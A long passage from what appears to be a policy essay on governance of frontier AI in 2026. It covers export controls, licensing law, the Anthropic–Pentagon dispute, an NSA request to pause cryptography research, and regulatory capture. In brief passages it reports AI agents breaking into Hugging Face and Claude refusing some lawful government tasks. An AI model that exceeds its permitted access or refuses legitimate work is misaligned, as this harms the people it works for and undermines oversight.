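The Economist argued in July 2026 that other countries should expect Washington and Beijing to do more than restrict dangerous AI abilities, which those countries might accept for the sake of safety even if it delayed their access. Under Trump, the United States has used its allies' military dependence as leverage in negotiations, and could one day use their dependence on AI in the same way. China has already used other countries' dependence on rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need, as leverage. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, told the magazine that the question for a country cut off from American models and data centres would be whether its factories could still run.

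Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, was less certain. It agreed that governments have often used security as an excuse to protect their own industries. But China had been gaining economic influence by spreading cheap models and would lose some of it by holding them back, which suggests that its security concerns may be genuine.

The October draft contains evidence for both views. Its ban on exporting tools that attack critical infrastructure is easy to justify on security grounds. Requiring a licence for a model because it receives many requests is harder to justify, since heavy use is a sign of commercial success more than of danger. The same announcement would restrict solar-panel technology. The Commerce Ministry also promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. The ministry appears to be offering access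 as a diplomatic favour.

The evidence of an economic motive is weaker for the American restrictions on models. The June directive hurt an American company's sales, and the government lifted it within three weeks. But The Economist's prediction doesn't depend on the motive, because even a government that restricts a model for good reasons learns how much other countries will concede to get it back.

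### How much insurance can a country buy?

The Economist recommends that countries build data centres at home. These would protect them if a foreign supplier cut off their computing power, and would let them switch to open-weight models if they lost access to frontier models. A government can keep running weights it has already downloaded, even if the American or Chinese government later restricts access to them.

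This insurance would keep existing services going, at some loss of quality, but it would become less valuable every month. Suppose a country loses access to closed models and nobody publishes better open weights. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the country would fall about another 28 points behind in two years, which is more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Local engineers could recover part of the loss by improving the downloaded model. An old model might still summarise a hospital's notes well enough, but a bank relying on one to defend itself against attackers with new models would be in much more trouble.

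New open weights would slow the decline, but many of the best come from China. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and Singapore built its national AI programme on it. A country that relied on Qwen in case Washington cut off access to American models would depend on Beijing's export policy and on Alibaba's willingness to keep publishing. Alibaba has already held back its latest weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes similar uncertainty ahead for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen.

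Data centres have a similar problem, because they depend on advanced chips that are under US export controls. Installed chips are a much safer source of computing power than a contract with a foreign cloud company, but a country may need US approval again to add more or replace them.

This protection also takes years to get. The Economist puts the average wait for a connection to the electricity grid at two years in the United States, three in Britain and India, and three and a half in South Korea and Germany. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that a nine-month delay harms a data centre's finances nearly as much as doubling its electricity bill for life. The Economist would speed up permits and let data centres generate their own power, but sees no need for subsidies because AI companies are desperate for computing power.

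That demand gives other countries something to bargain with. A government could offer sites for data centres in return for a promise of the same models that Americans get. American developers might also lobby on behalf of large customers, because they need the revenue. Neither the promise nor the lobbying would have stopped the June directive, which Anthropic opposed but obeyed within hours.

A few countries could retaliate. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, South Korea makes memory, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines that chipmakers need. The Economist advises these countries to protect these industries and bargain with both powers, while treating democratic America as the better partner. For a country that has no such industry and could not have a data centre ready before 2029, the cheapest precaution is to download good open-weight models while they are available and check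 that its hospitals and power companies can operate using them.

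## Is a government or a company easier to hold to account?

The US government seems easier for Americans to hold to account than Anthropic or OpenAI. Americans can vote against the officials who restrict a model, and sometimes sue them, but they have no vote at either company. Yet in 2026 the government disclosed less about how it decided than the companies did. People outside the United States have little say when the US government restricts a model.

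### A trade-off from economics

*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) describes two dangers that every society faces. "Disorder" is the harm private parties do to each other through theft, fraud, accidents or monopoly pricing. "Dictatorship" is the harm done by the state and its officials, including when they help established firms keep out competitors. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other, because a state strong enough to prevent private harm can also do harm itself.

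Four ways of controlling business can be ranked by how much power they give to officials. Market discipline gives them the least, since a firm behaves well to keep its reputation and customers. Private lawsuits give some power to a judge. Under regulation, the state writes rules, inspects firms and punishes violations, and under state ownership it takes over the activity completely.

Company control over access to AI is near the mild end of this scale, because customers can leave and sometimes sue. Licensing is a form of regulation. A state-owned project, in which the government builds the frontier models itself, is at the far end.

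The best arrangement is the one with the least total harm from officials and private actors. Each increase in official power usually prevents less private harm than the one before, so a society should stop adding official power when a little more would cause as much harm as it prevents.

The best arrangement can depend on whether officials are held to account, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose company control leads to 60 units of private harm and 5 of official abuse, licensing to 30 and 20, and a state-owned project to 20 and 50. The totals are 65, 50 and 70, so licensing is best. Now suppose officials can refuse licences in secret and no court will hear a complaint, so abuse under licensing rises to 50. Licensing then totals 80, which is worse than company control's unchanged 65.

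Djankov and colleagues likewise think that countries with effective, open government and a free press can safely allow more state intervention. They find the case for regulation strongest where one side of a transaction is much more powerful than the other, as when the public buys shares from a company that knows far more about its own finances. A hospital dealing with a frontier developer is in a similarly weak position. Djankov and colleagues accept state ownership of prisons, the police and the army, where private control would be too dangerous, but point to the poor record of public enterprises in other sectors. Supporters of a national AI project would therefore have to show that private control of frontier models is also too dangerous.

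The scale fits AI badly in some ways, because it counts only states as ruling over people. Marciniak argues that a technology company practises "private governance" when it uses its terms of service to decide what research people may do or whose account stays open. The economists would have to count an unfair refusal by such a company as disorder, alongside theft, although for the person refused it is much more like a bad decision by a government office.

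The calculation also requires measuring both kinds of harm in the same units. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people, and a small change in that estimate could reverse the conclusion.

A national licence does little about foreign models or weights that are already public, but it gives officials power over everyone at home. The economists recognise that some policies do badly on both counts. Price controls, for example, let officials play favourites and also lead to queues and bribery. The June directive against Fable 5 may be another such policy, since officials used a great deal of discretion to stop something that rival models could already do.

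### Six tests

Whether licensing is better than company control therefore depends largely on how well people can hold officials and companies to account. Six tests help compare the two.

| Test | US government in 2026 | US government under a lawful licensing scheme | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None; the threshold is classified and the framework secret | Clear standards | Detailed at Anthropic, broad at OpenAI |
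| Reasons for a decision | Few, even to Anthropic | Reasons that a court can examine | No general duty to give any |
| Appeal | Export law blocks most lawsuits, and a mere request leaves little to challenge | Review by a court | No known appeal, though Anthropic accepts new applications |
| Who can remove the decider | Voters, indirectly | Voters, indirectly | Directors and controlling shareholders |
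| Alternatives after a refusal | Other models, unless officials restrict those too | The same | Rival companies, unless they apply the same rules |
| Means of coercion | Fines, prosecution and prison | The same | Closing an account or suing |

A government that followed a good licensing law would do better than the companies on criteria, reasons and appeals. The US government of 2026 did worse than the companies on criteria and hardly better on reasons and appeals. However well officials behave, the companies do better on alternatives and coercion, because a customer can stop using a company but would have to move abroad to leave a government.

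### What the law would demand of a licensing scheme

The First Amendment is the most obvious obstacle to licensing. Mark and Scher doubt that it covers model weights, but they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will protect models anyway. There is some precedent for such protection in the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, a researcher who challenged export rules that required a licence for an encryption program he had written. A federal court treated his code as speech, largely because he used it to exchange ideas with other researchers, but the case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

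If releasing a model is speech, requiring a licence to release it is a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Such a licensing scheme can be lawful, but only if the government publishes clear standards, decides promptly, lets applicants go to court, and bears the burden of justifying a refusal. A classified threshold would be hard to defend under these rules.

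Courts require less justification for a restriction on speech when it has nothing to do with what the speaker says. That would help the government only in part, because many safety tests judge the content of a model's answers, such as whether they include instructions for a biological weapon. To restrict speech because of its content, the government needs a compelling reason and must not restrict much more than that reason requires.

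Mark and Scher think it could meet this standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching law and peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist organisations, without proof that any attack was imminent. A future danger might therefore be enough. In 2025 Mark and Scher expected some judges to find the threat of bioweapons convincing and the loss of human control over AI too abstract, but the break-in at Hugging Face has since made loss of control easier to explain to a judge.

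Administrative law, which governs how agencies act, adds more conditions. A 2022 ruling about power plants requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it settles a question of great economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its powers. An agency must also explain its decisions, and a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if officials ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted their own evidence.

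Review and public comment can add up to 240 days to the time needed to write a major rule and answer the comments. The White House budget office can spend 90 days reviewing the draft, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final version. If the best models kept gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, they would gain about 9 points in 240 days, nearly half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Approval to collect information from the companies can take more than 200 days.

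Once it had rules, an agency could decide each application much faster, but the rules would keep going out of date. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI licensing from budget-office review and public comment. Agencies can already skip public comment in emergencies or on military and foreign affairs, and a 2012 government survey found that they issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. The exemption would let the agency keep its rules current, but outsiders would lose their formal chance to object when officials decide what counts as dangerous, and the courts would have to catch more of the mistakes.

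A company about to lose a licence would normally have a right to notice, a hearing and an impartial decision. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. The government may act without a full hearing if the danger is urgent, as when a city seizes diseased food. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a truly dangerous model the same way.

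This protection would favour established companies. A right to a hearing depends on already having a legitimate claim to something, and a newcomer applying for its first licence may have none. Lawmakers could fix this by giving every applicant a hearing, but this would cause more delay.

The Constitution offers some help to a company that officials single out. In 2000 the Supreme Court sided with a homeowner whose village refused to connect her to the water supply unless she gave it rights over a 33-foot strip of her land. The village had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. But officials need only a rational basis for treating one company differently, and Mark and Scher think AI developers would rarely win such a case.

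### How officials can avoid these limits

The Commerce Department's June letter took Fable 5 off the market without most of this procedure. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The department did not explain which military use it feared.

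In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) objected that the public learned of the decision from Anthropic and that nobody in the industry could have planned for it. Frazier also thought that officials worried about cyber abilities should have been writing to other developers with similar models. The second objection became somewhat weaker two weeks later, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

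The legal basis was doubtful too. US export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or its code. In 2016 the department itself had said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The rules on release to foreigners inside the United States also already leave out the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. This weakens one reply officials could make, that a foreign company might train its own model on Fable's answers (known as distillation).

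Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and thought export law might cover particular answers, such as information that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. But Rozenshtein also called the directive a "standardless export letter" and noted that in January the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

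Such a directive is hard to challenge in court, though a judge might well have struck this one down. Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export decisions from it. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), twenty-two states and the District of Columbia challenged new export rules for files used to print guns. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that Congress had made the Commerce Department's export decisions, in effect, unreviewable. The third complained that the new system would escape proper oversight. The ruling binds only federal courts in the western United States, and a company could still try a constitutional claim, but the company could not make the usual argument that officials had acted arbitrarily.

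Anthropic negotiated over the directive instead of suing, but one of its customers sued, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, had developers in Canada who could no longer legally use the models. It told a court in Washington on 23 June that the harm was "existential". When asked about the case, Anthropic said it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership". A week later the government lifted the controls, which made most of Legion's requests to the court moot.

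Anthropic, the company with the most at stake, had strong reasons for not testing whether the order was legal. It needed the department's consent to get its product back quickly, and it will need officials' goodwill for later models. A wilful breach of export law can also bring up to 20 years in prison, which discourages a company from ignoring an order while waiting for a court to rule.

A request is even harder to challenge in court than a letter. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, no agency had ordered it to, so a judge would have had no decision to overturn.

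Customers know even less than the developer. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The National that outsiders did not know how officials decided who could use the models. The group holds that the First Amendment protects people who use AI as well as those who build it, and that this protection includes a right to receive information. That would give a customer who was refused access a claim separate from the developer's, but only if the customer could find out that the government was behind the refusal.

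### Access for one political party

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, gives an example of what secrecy might allow. Before an election, the administration could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Republicans would then have newer models than Democrats for the campaign, and the public might never find out. Conner also imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

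Conner presents both cases as hypothetical. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. A month's head start amounts to about one point on Epoch AI's index, which would do little to improve a party's leaflets. The head start could matter much more if the new model were unusually good at finding weaknesses in the other party's computer systems.

The Democrats would have a strong case if they could prove the motive, because the First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for their political views. But they would first have to learn that a list existed and who was on it, and a lawsuit would probably outlast the campaign. Publishing the criteria and the list of partners would make this kind of abuse much harder to hide.

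A company could favour one party too, and the First Amendment wouldn't stop it. Campaign-finance law might stop it from giving one party free access, but not necessarily from selling access only to that party. If one company refused the Democrats, they could try Google or OpenAI, whereas a government that influenced every company's access list could shut them out everywhere. However, a company's preference might last for decades, while the party that controls the government changes fairly often.

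### A judge before the shutdown, or voters and courts after it

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the government to persuade a judge before it shuts down any model. Cato compares this to a search warrant, which officials usually need even in national security cases. One named agency would bring the case under criteria set by law and would have to prove the danger. A judge would still hear urgent cases, but more quickly. Cato argues that officials have little reason to weigh free speech against safety, whereas judges do so regularly.

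Such a hearing would probably have been practical in June. Amazon raised the alarm on a Thursday night, and the directive arrived late on Friday afternoon. A judge could have heard an urgent application in between, and Anthropic's engineers could have explained that other models could do the same thing.

The criteria are a weaker part of the proposal. The Cato Institute favors a threshold from draft legislation by Anthropic, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is clear after a disaster, but before one a judge would have to predict whether a jailbreak might lead to such harm, and experts might disagree as sharply as Anthropic and the government did. Cato accepts that protecting speech would slow the response to a real emergency.

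Defenders of government control can reply that officials already answer to voters and courts after they act. Courts have sometimes intervened. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that a judge temporarily blocked the sanctions on Anthropic when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Public criticism may also have helped in June. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the commerce secretary with their concerns, and the controls ended within three weeks.

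Elections work too slowly to help someone who needs a model this month. Voters gave Democrats control of Congress in November 2026, which may lead to new laws, but the next presidential election is not until 2028. Few people choose a president because of one decision about AI, and voters can't judge a framework they aren't allowed to read. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned in October that the power to sanction AI companies still faced "few clear limits". War on the Rocks, a defence website that is not especially hostile to state power, called the government's process "opaque, unpredictable, and vulnerable to politics and personality".

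Voters, journalists, Congress and judges can together remove or overrule officials. The government is the only outsider with comparable power over an AI company's managers.

### What restrains a company

Constitutional rights mostly protect people from the state. If Anthropic denies a researcher access because of their opinions, the researcher has no First Amendment claim against the company. The First Amendment may even help Anthropic, since corporations also have free-speech rights and could use them to challenge a law that forced them to serve everyone.

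European law makes a similar distinction. Marciniak explains that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but doesn't make every business decision a question of rights. Companies must still obey ordinary laws on privacy, competition, consumer protection and employment. These laws give customers some protection against misuse of their data or unfair contracts, but rarely give anyone a right to be accepted as a customer.

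The law also has a gap when a company's AI harms a stranger. A company usually has to pay for damage an employee does in the course of its business. According to the Cato Institute, American law doesn't extend this rule to AI agents, and it probably can't deal with harm from agents a company uses only internally, like those that broke into Hugging Face. The institute suggests making companies bear the costs of such harm so that they have a reason to prevent it.

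Competition can correct some abuses that the law doesn't cover. If one company refuses a harmless customer or charges too much, a rival can profit by accepting that customer or charging less, as the competing security programmes of 2026 showed.

A customer has to be able to leave, however, and Marciniak points out that this gets harder once an organisation has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one supplier. If changing suppliers would cost a hospital $200,000, its current supplier can impose terms that cost the hospital almost that much before leaving makes sense. Shared tools and data formats would lower the cost of switching, and so reduce the supplier's power.

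Competition is better at protecting people from unfair refusals than at protecting the public from a dangerous release, because it does nothing for people who aren't customers. If their bank loses money in an AI-assisted attack, they have no account with the developer to cancel. Competition can even increase the danger, because a company that takes longer over safety tests may lose sales to one that doesn't.

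### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Shareholders can usually replace a public company's managers, but at Anthropic they mostly can't. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their joint company.

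The founders can keep their voting control even after giving away 80% of their stakes in Anthropic, as each has pledged to do. That control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. By comparison, an American president can be elected only twice.

Under this arrangement, trustees without stock have less reason to give in if ordinary shareholders push for an early release that would earn money but endanger other people. But it also protects the founders' bad decisions. The trust is a real check because it could choose directors who would replace the management, but the public doesn't elect the trustees, the company can amend the trust's powers, and customers have no vote in any of this.

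Under a reorganisation completed in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Such a power can be weak in practice, as an earlier non-profit board found when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Employees and investors had more influence than the board, and neither group represents the public.

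Employees are also among the few people who know enough to raise an alarm. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

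The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that guards dangerous technology needs rules about sensitive information, and someone can break them while doing useful safety work. But OpenAI itself investigated the conduct, judged it and announced the result. Even if it judged correctly, other employees may now think twice before telling an evaluator something awkward. Governments have the same problem, since they also dismiss people who disclose secrets.

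Outside researchers can't easily check AI companies. Marciniak observes that some universities depend on free cloud services from the industry they would be checking. METR can investigate only what a developer lets it see. A court or a regulator with legal powers could demand a company's documents, so in this respect a government can make a company more accountable than competition can.

### Whom the public trusts

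Americans had little confidence in either the government or AI companies even before the disputes of 2026. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that about six in ten adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew asked these questions in August 2024, before any American had lost access to a frontier model by government order, and did not ask who should decide which people may use one.

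## Do governments and AI companies restrain or strengthen each other?

Governments and AI companies both restrain and strengthen each other. In 2026 Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms and survived, though the department found another supplier the same day. Governments and companies can also help each other through rules that burden the leading firms' competitors and through private deals that outsiders can't check.

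### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic sold Claude to the Defense Department but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten privacy. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

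Department officials also argued, on practical grounds, that commanders couldn't be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept its two prohibitions.

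Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would not drop the limits. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which went far beyond the government refusing to buy from it.

That night OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. Sam Altman said it ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the contract allowed the models to be used for any lawful purpose, and its limits relied heavily on existing law, which a government can change or reinterpret. After strong criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

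Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. The law in the San Francisco case defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation made under that law was unlawful. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government and had no good reason to expect sabotage, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

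The law in the Washington case is broader, covering any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". But the two judges held that the label depends on what a company does, whatever its reasons, and that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work. They also rejected the free-speech claim because they thought the department had acted over the contract terms, not Anthropic's public views. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

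The appeals ruling left the San Francisco decision in place. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from buying Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

A company can refuse the government and stay in business. Anthropic's Pentagon contract had been worth at most $200 million, and in November it made the largest initial share offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A company that depended on military contracts could hardly have taken the same risk. Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the government directly, since the government could get similar abilities from OpenAI. It may have restrained the government indirectly by making surveillance a public issue, which OpenAI then had to address in its own contract.

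The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected officials, not a chief executive, should decide how a democracy uses lawful force. But Anthropic could only decline to help with the surveillance or the weapons. It couldn't forbid them, and the department remained free to buy from someone else. If the department considers a supplier unreliable, buying elsewhere seems a sufficient response. Hegseth's original ban on all business with Anthropic is much harder to defend, since it would have punished the company in markets unrelated to the military.

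### The request to pause cryptography research

In the autumn, the National Security Agency quietly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and messages secret, and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that The New York Times broke the story in early December.

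VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

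In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials about what to disclose. They did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. Instead they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that this appeared to confirm the tests were continuing, though VandeHei found it unclear which companies had paused.

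If AFP is right, the companies kept their research going and gave officials a large say over what the public would learn. They were in a better position than Anthropic had been in February because the agency needed them to explain what they had found, no contract was at stake, and two rivals that rarely take a joint position were making the same argument. On 30 November, weeks after the reported request, Anthropic had published a new attack on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards. However, it may have finished that research earlier, and the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

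The private talks began in the summer, but those outside them, such as hospitals, had to wait for the agency's public warning in December. Secrecy made sense because announcing a weakness before banks and websites can replace their encryption helps attackers. But it also let the companies plan with knowledge that others lacked. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems to safer encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

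VandeHei also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but praises the work on encryption as smart and proactive. If this is accurate, it considerably strengthens Conner's claim that the United States has de facto licensing, since officials would have blocked models that customers had never heard of. VandeHei doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether their developers objected.

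### How regulation can serve the regulated

A company may also want the state to control its industry. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and benefit from it. Firms can seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on rival products, or fixed prices. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

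The theory depends on how costs and benefits are spread. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings ten firms $10 million each. Each firm will pay for a lobbyist to support the rule, and no customer will bother to fight it over a dollar. Politicians need votes and money, so the firms often win. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks competed less with the railways.

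Before co-writing *The New Comparative Economics*, Simeon Djankov, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer counted the official steps needed to open an ordinary small business in 85 countries (*The Regulation of Entry*, 2002). Canada required 2 and the Dominican Republic 21. The official cost, excluding bribes, averaged 47% of annual income per person. Countries with heavier rules had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but they did not have better products, cleaner water or fewer accidental poisonings. More democratic countries tended to have lighter rules.

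These findings count against the assumption that requiring permission protects the public. They give less support to Stigler's version of capture, because the economists concluded that the main winners were politicians and officials, who can charge for granting permission. In AI, too, the office that grants permission may abuse the system as readily as the firms do. But the study found correlations, and a country may have both heavy rules and corruption because it is badly governed. Registering a small shop is also very different from testing a model that can attack a power grid, so the study is a better argument against licensing every AI start-up than against testing the few most capable models.

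In 2023, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against AI licensing in Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They said criminals would ignore a licence requirement, so the state would have to monitor data centres, and falling costs would force it to monitor ever smaller ones. The cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had taken 384 chips and 60 days, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at Amazon's hourly prices. Kapoor and Narayanan put the true figure below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most.

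Licensing only a few companies would leave people dependent on a handful of models. Thousands of applications built on one model share its security flaws. If all employers used the same hiring tool, they could all reject the same applicant. The few suppliers would also influence what people may say to a chatbot, and perhaps what they believe. Licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

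Kapoor and Narayanan were right that a given AI ability gets cheaper over time, and even a few years of exclusive access now looks optimistic. Anthropic was the only company with a dangerous cyber skill for about seven months. But the newest models still cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the state could license only those models without monitoring every small data centre.

### The charge against Amodei

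On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law that would subject frontier developers to outside testing and let the government block dangerous models. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the proposal obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report his argument that the law's costs are fixed, so big companies can absorb them and small ones can't.

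Fixed costs support Sacks's argument. If compliance costs every company $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual sales spends 0.05% of its sales on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in sales spends 50%.

According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks also alleged that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Frontier models use about a hundred times as much. A start-up that adapted an open-weight model above that threshold might take on all the duties of a frontier developer. This is an opponent's account of private lobbying, and Anthropic may have had no sinister motive, since the EU's AI Act uses the same number. But the choice of threshold would matter a great deal, because 10^25 would cover the largest released Chinese models, which used about 2 × 10^25 operations, while 10^26 would exempt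 them.

Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and in August 2026 he compared Amodei's idea of federal oversight to the queue at a driving-licence office, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Critics who want more regulation than Sacks does are suspicious too. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and questioned whether the industry should police itself. OhmyNews found the timing odd because Google had just released Gemini 4, which by some assessments beat Claude at coding.

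Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects to the proposed auditors because it expects them to come from organisations linked to Anthropic through funding and personal relationships. The article is hostile and treats any connection as control. Still, AI safety is a small field, and a law requiring outside auditors would need to exclude people with a financial interest in the companies they audit.

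In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture. The November essay answers part of that charge. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies and would base limits on what a model can do instead of how much computing power it uses.

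A high threshold would meet most of Sacks's objection, because a start-up that never trained a frontier model would pay nothing. It would do less for a challenger about to reach the threshold, which would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. A higher threshold would also exempt more of the smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these too, especially those that users can download and alter.

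Anthropic can also point to a recent delay as evidence that it cares about more than its lead. It put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, or a third of the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record.

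However, Anthropic might be taking these steps for good publicity or to make a binding law more likely. Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement, although they were recovering from a fall the week before. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't, which fits the record better than either side's version.

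AI and chip companies also have different interests in regulation. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on the export of advanced technology such as Nvidia's chips. The bills would hurt Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but they might also be good security policy. Because a law can serve both a company and the public, its threshold, its cost to newcomers and its rules on who may be an auditor are a better basis for judging it than Amodei's motives.

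### Companies that bargain alone

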